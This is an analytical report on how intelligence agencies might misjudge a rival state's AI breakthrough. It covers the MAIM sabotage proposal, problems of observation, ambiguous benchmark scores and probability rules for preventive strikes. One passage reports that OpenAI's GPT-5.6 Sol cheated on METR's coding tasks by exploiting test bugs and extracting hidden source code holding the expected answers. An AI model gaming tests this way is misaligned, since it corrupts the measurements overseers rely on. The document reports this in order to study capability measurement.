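# False alarms in detecting a rival state's AI breakthrough

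## Why a state might act on signs of a rival's AI breakthrough

Intelligence officials raise a breakthrough alarm when they tell decision-makers that, in their judgement, a rival state has reached or is about to reach an AI capability that could give it a decisive advantage. Some strategists in the United States want governments to be ready to use sabotage, cyberattack or military force preventively, to stop the rival from gaining that advantage. The best-known version of this idea appeared in March 2025. By September 2026 a Chinese state newspaper was denouncing a Washington think tank for discussing it.

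Suppose an intelligence agency tells its president that a rival is a few weeks from completing a decisive AI system. The agency has counted large deliveries of AI chips and read messages in which engineers discuss a result they do not intend to publish. A cyber unit has a plan to corrupt the system during training, and if that fails, the air force can bomb the data centre where it is being trained. Nobody on the president's side has seen the system. An attack based on a wrong report would mean that one nuclear power had attacked another over nothing, but if the report is right, waiting may make it too late for an attack to help. Strategists have discussed each of these measures in print.

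### The advantage that strategists fear

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if only one state had superintelligence, AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

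"Superintelligence Strategy" describes two degrees of advantage that a state might gain from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for example by using a cyberweapon to suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat those deterrents. AI might locate the submarines and mobile launchers needed for a retaliatory strike, or make missile defence good enough to stop one. The paper compares the state left behind to the Aztecs facing the Conquistadors.

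"Superintelligence Strategy" presents an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research carried out by fully autonomous AI systems, as the most worrying route to a breakthrough. In its example, one system does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its owner copies it 10,000 times. Even if all this labour sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A lead of a few months could then grow to years while the trailing state was still debating its evidence. The rival might also lose control of its AI, which would threaten every other state whatever the rival had intended. A frightened government therefore has a motive to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

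Hendrycks and his co-authors cite two precedents for this kind of fear. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Other analysts doubt that a lead in AI would bring so large an advantage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the proposal, questioned whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two were probably only months apart. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He argues that a state that built AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence at a tolerable cost, and might sometimes fail.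 If a lead converts slowly into power, a government that responds to an alarm by waiting for better evidence loses little, and the case for striking early is much weaker.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues fear a strategic monopoly, so they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could attack without suffering ruinous retaliation. They argue that no great power will do nothing while a rival builds something that threatens its survival. They also argue that AI projects are easy to damage, because insiders and hackers can get at them and because they need huge data centres that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre could make construction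 take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. They conclude that each state can expect rivals to disable a bid for monopoly before it succeeds, and so has a reason not to make one.

The threat comes in steps, so that a state can show alarm without going straight to war. The authors give an example of such an escalation ladder, here from the lowest rung to the highest:

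| Rung | Actions in the example by Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
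| Kinetic attack | Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against assets unrelated to AI |

They think the physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid them. They also want each side to know the escalation ladder beforehand, since a government that mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war may respond as if it were one. This is one argument for planning responses early, because an improvised attack is harder for its target to interpret.

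A state that sabotages a rival under MAIM acts on a forecast, whereas a nuclear power that retaliates is responding to an attack. MAIM therefore relies heavily on intelligence. Under the proposal, a project can expect to be disabled if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so a mistaken belief would set off the same attack as a correct one.

To form that belief, a state has to know where the rival's computers are and what they are doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to supply much of this information, and suggest that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. They add that developers cannot easily predict the outcome of a training run, which they count as an advantage because it makes sabotage easier to hide. This unpredictability also limits espionage, because a spy reading the engineers' messages cannot learn what a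 run will produce if the engineers do not know.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. It argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another to check for hidden missile deployments. It also suggests using AI inspectors, an idea it calls speculative, to examine code on site and report only whether a facility was creating a destabilizing model. Until a rival admits inspectors of some kind, the state that fears it has to judge from outside whether its AI projects are destabilizing.

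### Two ways to be wrong

Jason Ross Arnold criticized the MAIM proposal in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers. He thinks MAIM is a useful start but doubts that the United States or China could tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones accurately and in time. He names two errors that could result. A false positive is an alarm that officials raise when no breakthrough has happened or is near. A false negative is a real breakthrough that raises no alarm. This report also counts an alarm that comes too late to act on as a false negative.

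In his example of a false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is in fact preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials in Washington activate their sabotage plans, unless these have already started automatically, and China retaliates. The analysts counted the chips correctly but misjudged their purpose, so a better satellite would not have helped them. In his example of a false negative, American agencies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

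Arnold traces both errors to four problems of observation:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies when new algorithms, architectures or more efficient use of data can matter as much, as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 suggested in January 2025.
- Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies or inspectors to follow.
- Development will probably spread over many laboratories and sites, so that no agency can watch all of it.
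- Espionage is itself provocative, because the access that lets a state monitor a project also lets it steal the project's secrets.

These problems get worse when both states know about them. If a government thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence, it has reason to expect an attack, and therefore to attack first. Arnold calls this a preemptive spiral. One state's false positive can then lead the other to attack, even though neither has a breakthrough.

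### The authors' defence

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered Arnold and other critics a month later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They concede that poor visibility and sudden advances raise the odds of conflict, but argue that any race for superintelligence would carry these dangers, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. States would still spy on each other and be tempted to strike. In their view, an agreed escalation ladder, continuing talks and inspection would at least give states a more structured way to handle that temptation.

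This is a good argument for MAIM over an unregulated race. It is less useful to an official who has to judge a particular alarm, because that alarm could still be false even if every version of the race produces false positives.

David Abecassis, a critic of the strategy that Hendrycks and Khoja defend, argued that recursive AI self-improvement might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. If they are right, an agency can spend some of that time looking for a second source before anyone acts, which it could not do on Abecassis's timeline.

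Hendrycks and Khoja also address the critics' complaint that MAIM lacked redlines, the thresholds whose crossing would provoke sabotage. They name one, a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation with full autonomy, and reject "AGI" because the term means too little to serve as a redline. They deny, however, that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. The example is fair for deterrence, where the rival has to guess where the line is. But a government that receives an alarm still has to decide whether its evidence is enough to act on, so it needs a standard even if it never publishes one.

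They also suggest that escalation can reveal a rival's intentions. If the rival shrugs off early sabotage, refuses to negotiate and hardens its data centres, they argue, other states will have "ample confirmation" that it is belligerent. This inference looks weak, because a state whose cloud computing service had just suffered an unprovoked cyberattack would also have good reason to harden it and to distrust the people demanding an inspection. Sabotage after a false positive could therefore cause the behaviour that seems to confirm the alarm.

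### The debate of 2026

In a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published on 27 August 2026, Stokes considers what Washington and Beijing would do as each came closer to AGI. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific programme. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not predict that it will arrive. He warns that the phases of the contest might blur together if AGI's emergence were neither discrete nor observable. He also judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley.

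Stokes lists options for a state that has fallen behind, including sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and then bombs and missiles. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls physical attack the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. None of the nine recommendations in the report's summary is to carry out a strike, but CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, and run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

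At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that strikes based on how China might later use its data centres would be reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

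Press accounts sometimes confused assessing an option with recommending it. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), kept the distinction, but TechRadar's, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, lost it. Wilkins reports Stokes as writing that a lagging United States "could" try to sabotage the leader's systems, while TechRadar reports him as saying that it "should". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, then treated the report as advocacy. Its article *Military strikes on China's data centers* likened talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism, and warned that any country's supercomputers or power grids might be the next to be labelled a "strategic threat". Chinese analysts can misjudge American intentions just as easily as American analysts can misjudge a purchase of chips.

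Stokes proposes that officials work out which evidence would justify an attack. Whether or not they favour attacking, doing this would bring their government close to having a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts a planned response once it is met. That can be a safeguard, since people who set the standard when things are calm may set it higher than people who have just heard that they have three weeks to act. It can also do harm if the condition is easy to meet by accident and having a plan makes it harder to refuse to act.

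No government has publicly announced a trigger for sabotaging or striking a rival's AI project. Stokes called for agencies to begin the assessment, which suggests that he knew of no finished one, though secret plans may exist. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence services and cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's AI developers and prepare attacks on its data centres, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. A state may therefore have the means to attack long before it has decided what evidence would justify using them.

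## Deciding what event the alarm should detect

An intelligence agency has to define a breakthrough before anyone can judge whether an alarm was right. "A capability that could give a decisive advantage" is too vague, because an advantage can't be observed directly. The agency has to choose something narrower that it can observe, such as a training run of a certain size or a score on a certain test. Otherwise, two analysts with the same evidence can disagree about whether an alarm is true and still be unable to settle it years later.

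Experts have not agreed on a definition of AGI that the agency could borrow. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), each contributor defines AGI in their own way because the editors did not ask them to use a particular definition. Most of the definitions add some autonomy to the broad human-level performance that Stokes requires, but they do not specify which tasks count or how much autonomy is enough.

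### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, in Kazakhstan. In July the Central Intelligence Agency had put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. On 3 September an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filter papers. Chemists found fission products in the dust, and a panel of scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer agreed that these came from an atomic explosion. President Truman told the public about the explosion on 23 September.

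Analysts trying to forecast the Soviet bomb had to guess how much uranium the Soviet Union had and how fast its engineers were solving their problems. They could confirm the bomb from dust alone, because a nuclear explosion happens at a single moment and scatters material across borders, where chemists can recognize it. The Soviet government had announced nothing, but that did not prevent detection.

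But the radioactive dust from the 1949 test arrived too late for prevention, because the Soviet Union already had a working bomb. Judged as advance warning, the monitoring produced a false negative. A state that wants to stop a breakthrough needs evidence before it happens, and before the test the analysts were guessing.

An AI breakthrough would leave much less physical evidence. A finished AI system is a file of numbers, which its developer can keep on its own computers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges that secret AI research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to that analysis, developers produced around half of these innovations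 with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight such chips fit in one server, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer who wants to push the frontier has to test them with far more computing power, which is easier to detect. A breakthrough might therefore be invisible at first and become visible as the developer scales it up. The closest thing to radioactive dust would probably be evidence of the system's use, such as cyberattacks that no known tool could have carried out, and like the dust, it would come after the event.

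### Four events to choose from

| Event | What an outsider could observe | How early it comes | How often it would occur without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a given size | Chips, buildings and power use, but not the purpose of the run | Before the system exists | Often, since commercial models need large runs too |
| A measured capability | Test scores of released models; scores of secret models only through leaks or spying | After training, perhaps before use | Often, since most tests cover narrow tasks |
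| A given degree of AI R&D automation | Company statements, accounts from staff, stolen records | Possibly months or years before any military advantage | Unknown, but automation has already risen steeply without giving any state a decisive advantage |
| A decisive military advantage | New weapons, or an attack | Probably too late to prevent | Almost never |

None of these events is both early and reliably dangerous. The size of a training run is the easiest to define with a number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. GPT-4 had probably passed that figure by 2023, and other commercial models have passed it since. The threshold suits a regulator, who responds by asking for documents and safety tests, but it is a poor trigger for sabotage because it would have led a government to attack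 several chatbots.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but more false negatives, because capability can grow faster without a matching change in the size of training runs. Something like this happened recently at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company's models had begun to improve faster. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An agency that watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the change.

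A developer can also approach any threshold in small steps. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls this salami-slicing. The leading state adds a little computing capacity at a time, so its rival never sees a clear jump that would prompt it to intervene.

### What a test score can establish

An agency could instead wait until a system shows a dangerous skill. This is closer to what the agency fears, but testers can get very different scores from the same system, even when they have direct access to it.

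ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra, a model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in September 2026. Both appeared on the same day. The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

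- With the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%.

If a government had set its trigger at 80%, Astra would have met it under one harness and missed it under the other. The Standard harness tests models from different companies on the same terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with features that OpenAI designed for it. A rival that wants to know what Astra can do in practice should give more weight to the higher score, but should not compare it with older scores from the Standard harness.

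Journalists made this comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% score circulated alongside the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Standard harness. TNW had also printed the two figures together. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain from Sol to Astra was about 55 points instead of 92. That is still huge, and ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in capability. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

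OpenAI also had trouble interpreting its own model's results. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled the company because the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. The scores tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations.

Sol caused even more trouble in a coding test. METR gives a model more than 100 tasks, which take humans between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to calculate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected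 answer.

METR (2026) therefore published three estimates of Sol's time horizon. Counting cheating as failure, METR's normal practice, gives about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

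METR reached this conclusion with access to the model and the raw record of its reasoning, but a foreign agency would usually have much less. A spy who stole only the 270-hour figure might report a breakthrough, even though the 11.3-hour figure would suggest an unremarkable model. An agency should not necessarily ignore the cheating, either. Breaking into a test is a failure at the coding task, but it takes some of the same skills as breaking into other computers.

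### How much AI research AI systems do

AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves, is an attractive event to watch for because it could start the rapid progress that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, well before that progress produced a weapon. Anthropic now publishes a measure of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

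Other measures give very different percentages. In August, AI collaborated with humans or led the work in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Yet Anthropic found no area of research in which Claude worked with full autonomy. A government that promised to act when "half of AI research" was automated would have to specify which measure it meant.

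Claude agents produced the estimate that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work. Vlădescu (2026) explains in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* that one agent searched internal messages and documents for research tasks and identified about 15,000, another investigated how the work had been done, and a third rated the AI's contribution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

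For a rival, automation matters mainly if it speeds up progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not think it had doubled the pace. In November METR published a higher figure after eleven weeks inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

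Both findings may be correct, although they seem to conflict, because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times that rate, so AI would be making progress roughly 1.6 times as fast. A trigger of "twofold acceleration" could therefore be nearly met on METR's comparison but far from met on Anthropic's.

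METR's own estimate is also loose. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the assessment, says METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. A spy reading Anthropic's Slack would have seen the employees' figure without METR's reservations.

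Access to unpublished evidence did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

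Full autonomy, the redline that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, would be easier to define than a percentage, but it might come too late. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. METR's November findings support this objection, because Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

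### Military advantage

Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. An agency that waited for proof of that advantage would raise very few false alarms, but by the time it raised a true one, its government might no longer be able to respond.

Such an advantage may also be much harder to gain than MAIM's supporters assume. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. If Fearon is right, an alarm about a disarming strike would nearly always be false. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders who believed such an alarm might still act on it.

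Any definition of the event should reflect Delaney's point that superintelligence has no single threshold at which the first state to cross it automatically wins. The gap between the two sides matters instead. A rival that doubles its rate of progress gains little if the other side's laboratories have done the same, so an agency cannot judge the danger by studying the rival alone.

### Whether a takeoff would be visible

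Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks a state would probably notice a takeoff, the period in which automated research makes AI progress much faster. He writes about China watching the United States, but says the same logic applies in reverse. A very fast takeoff may catch the trailing state by surprise, while a very slow one may never give the leader a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff between these extremes, lasting months to years, is dangerous but likely slow enough for the trailing state to see the trend and respond.

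Delaney's counterpoint is that a large algorithmic breakthrough could cause an unexpected jump, though he considers this unlikely because progress has been fairly steady. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An acceleration is not a sudden jump, and analysts outside the leading companies detected this one. But it somewhat weakens Delaney's argument, because it shows that a new method can change the trend he relies on.

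Anthropic's recent acceleration supports him only in part. People noticed the acceleration, which began around October 2025, but METR didn't publish a precise estimate until November 2026. That estimate required the company's cooperation and still ranged from 1.3 to 3. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included models the company had not yet released. A foreign agency watching a secret project would lack data on unreleased models.

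The sudden jump that Delaney considers unlikely would also be the hardest kind of breakthrough to detect. If Scher is right that many new ideas need little computing power, a developer could make the discovery on a single server, and an outside agency would have no chance to notice it until the developer scaled it up. The amount of warning would depend on how long the scaling took.

Delaney also separates tracking a project from predicting its effects, which he thinks is far harder. China might know exactly what an American laboratory had built and still misjudge what it could do. Even if a takeoff were visible, officials would still have to decide when it had become a breakthrough. They could make that decision easier by writing down a definition in advance. For example, the definition could require that AI has at least doubled a particular project's rate of progress for six months, on a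 stated set of tests run under stated conditions, and that the project's lead over their own country's best systems has grown. An analyst could then report which parts of the definition the evidence supports and which are still guesses.

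## Setting the level of evidence that justifies action

A written definition tells analysts what to look for, but a government also has to decide how sure they must be before it acts. It needs to know the probability that the alarm is right and the probability above which acting is better than doing nothing. Both can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but nobody has measured most of the inputs for AI, so the worked examples below use invented figures.

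### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that the base rate of a breakthrough, its probability before anyone considers new evidence, is 1% in any month, or about 11% over a year. An agency has a warning system that detects 95% of real breakthroughs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the months without one. If the system raises an alarm, the probability that the alarm is right is about 16%, not 95%.

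Suppose a breakthrough happens in 100 out of 10,000 months, and a detection system catches 95 of them. In the other 9,900 months, it raises 495 false alarms. Of the 590 total alarms, 95 are right, or 16%. Officials would receive roughly five false alarms for every true one, even with the system working as designed.

Odds are easier to update with new evidence than probabilities are. The likelihood ratio of a signal is how many times more probable the signal is if the breakthrough is real than if it is not, here 95 divided by 5, or 19. The odds of a breakthrough were 1 to 99 before the alarm, so they are 19 to 99 after it, which is the same 16%. An alarm from a second, independent system of the same quality multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, or about 78%. If the second system raises no alarm, the odds after the first alarm are instead divided by 19, which returns the probability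 to 1%.

None of this holds if both reports rest on the same source. When two agencies read the same forged message, the second report would have arrived whether or not the message was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 16%. In many real cases, the reports are partly independent. Suppose the agencies share some of their data, so that when the first report is false, the second has a 30% chance of being false too. The second report then raises the probability only to 38%.

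The answer also depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 1% | 16% | 78% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |

Two advisers who trust the same warning system could disagree completely about an alarm because one of them already thought a breakthrough was likely and the other did not. There are no past breakthroughs to count, so the base rate has to be a judgement. Advisers should write down their estimates before an alarm arrives, when they have less reason to choose a number that supports what they already want to do.

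An agency can check its false-alarm rate more easily than its detection rate. It can run its indicators over past years, in which no state gained a decisive advantage from AI, and count how often they would have raised an alarm. It can't check the detection rate this way because it has no real breakthrough to test them on, so the 95% detection rate in the example is less certain than the false-alarm rate.

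### Why more indicators bring more false alarms

An agency that fears missing a breakthrough will want to watch many indicators. Suppose it follows twenty independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18% a month. If the agency alerts the president whenever any indicator fires, it has about a 91% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year.

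The agency could wait until two indicators fire in the same month. This cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1.7% a month and 18% a year, but the agency will miss more real breakthroughs. If each indicator has a 10% chance of firing in the month of a real breakthrough, requiring two instead of one lowers the chance of detecting the breakthrough that month from 88% to 61%.

Real indicators are rarely independent. One large order of chips could show up in customs records, electricity use and engineers' gossip. Indicators that share a cause tend to fire together, so the agency gets fewer false alarms, but each false alarm looks far more convincing than it should. Analysts who see eight indicators fire need to ask how many separate events triggered them.

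### A rule for acting

Whether a 16% probability justifies acting depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the breakthrough is real, L the loss if it is not stopped, e the chance that the response stops it, and C the loss caused by responding, including any retaliation.

| | The breakthrough is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | C, plus L if the response fails | C |
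| Do nothing | L | No loss |

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it responds, it pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − e) × L, because the response may fail. Responding is better when

p × e × L > C

Responding is justified when p, the probability that the breakthrough is real, exceeds C / (e × L), where C is the cost of responding, e is the chance that the response works, and L is the loss it would prevent. If the loss would be ten times the cost and the response always works, the threshold is 10%. If the response works only 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 33%. A single alarm, which puts the probability at 16%, justifies responding in the first case but not the second. Two independent alarms together put it at 78%, which is enough in both cases.

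As a rough guide to e, Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60%, assuming that China feared being disempowered and had carried out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. With e at 0.6 and L still ten times C, the bar is about 17%, so the 16% alarm falls just short. Delaney's figure is a personal judgement, and raising it by a few points would reverse the decision. A result this close to the bar mainly shows that the government needs better evidence.

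### When the possible loss is enormous

Under this rule, it seems that anyone can justify action by describing a terrible enough outcome. If L is a hundred times C and the response always works, the threshold falls to 1%, which is the base rate in the example. If L is a thousand times C, the threshold is 0.1%, below the base rate, so the rule justifies an attack without any alarm. Arnold describes a similar temptation in his AI Frontiers commentary. A frightened state may decide that retaliation would harm it less than the rival's permanent dominance, and the harm from failing to respond to a true threat then becomes existential.

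This argument depends on C being fixed and modest, which is unreasonable for an attack on a nuclear power. Suppose the attack carries a 10% risk of a war as bad as the rival's victory. C is then at least a tenth of L, however large L is, so the bar can't fall below 10%. If the attack works only 30% of the time, the bar can't fall below 33%. If the attack is more likely to start such a war than to succeed, no evidence can justify it. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the target may see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

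The attack may also fail. Delaney notes that the target could carry on in hardened underground data centres or spread its training over many sites. He also notes that these defences would take time to build, which the attacker could use to catch up. Either way, an attack would probably delay the rival. A government should therefore estimate e as the chance of a delay long enough to change the outcome. The estimate should assume that the breakthrough is real, because a rival that is truly close may have copied its model to places the attacker does not know about.

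An attack after a false alarm could create the danger it was meant to remove. A state that was only building a cloud computing service may conclude that it needs superintelligence to protect itself. Suppose that attacking a rival without a breakthrough raises its chance of later achieving one by ten percentage points. If L is ten times C and e is 0.3, the probability of a breakthrough needed to justify an attack then rises from 33% to 50%.

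Even after these corrections, a large L can justify a limited response to weak evidence, such as spending more on intelligence, and perhaps covert sabotage if the risk of war really is small. Bombing a data centre requires much stronger evidence.

### Waiting for another report

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can usually also wait for a second report. Take the 16% alarm again, with C at 10 units and a response that works 80% of the time. While it waits, the government looks for a second, independent signal with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and it responds only if that signal appears. The expected losses are:

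| Choice | If L is 100 | If L is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 16.1 | 161 |
| Respond now | 13.2 | 42.2 |
| Wait, if a response is sure to remain possible | 5.8 | 40.6 |

When L is 100, responding now is better than never responding, so a state following the rule would respond now. Waiting for the second report is much better than either, because most alarms are false and the second report identifies nearly all of the false ones.

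While officials wait for the second report, they may lose the chance to respond. This risk depends on how fast a takeoff would be, and Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Abecassis about that. With L at 100, acting immediately is better only if the risk is above 69%, but with L at 1,000, a risk of just over 1% is enough. Two officials can therefore agree about all the evidence but disagree about whether to wait a week, because one thinks the loss would be moderate and the other thinks it would be catastrophic.

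### Mistaken wars without a false signal

Political scientists have built formal models of preventive war in which one state watches a rival that may be developing a new weapon. In these models, the watching state can attack by mistake even when its intelligence never produces a false signal.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a rival that decides whether to invest in a military programme that would shift the balance of power. If the other state can see this decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and there is peace. If the investment may go undetected, the rival is tempted to complete it in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The other state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. For example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop it from obtaining nuclear weapons.

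The mathematical appendix by Debs and Monteiro shows how this works in a two-period game. Investing is costly for the rival and produces a signal with a known probability, and there is no signal if the rival does not invest. A signal leads to war, so the difficult decision comes when the state sees no signal. If the state never attacked in that case, the rival would gamble on a secret programme. If it always attacked, the rival would have no reason to start a secret programme, and the state would then have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably. The rival invests just often enough that, when there is no signal, the probability of a secret programme equals what the state would lose from war divided by what it would lose from the shift in power. This is the threshold from the rule above when an attack always works.

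Here are some results from their formulas for an invented case, in which the loss is ten times the cost of war and the programme costs the rival 30% of what it would gain:

| Chance of detecting a programme | Rival invests | State attacks after silence | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 57% | 59% | 84% |
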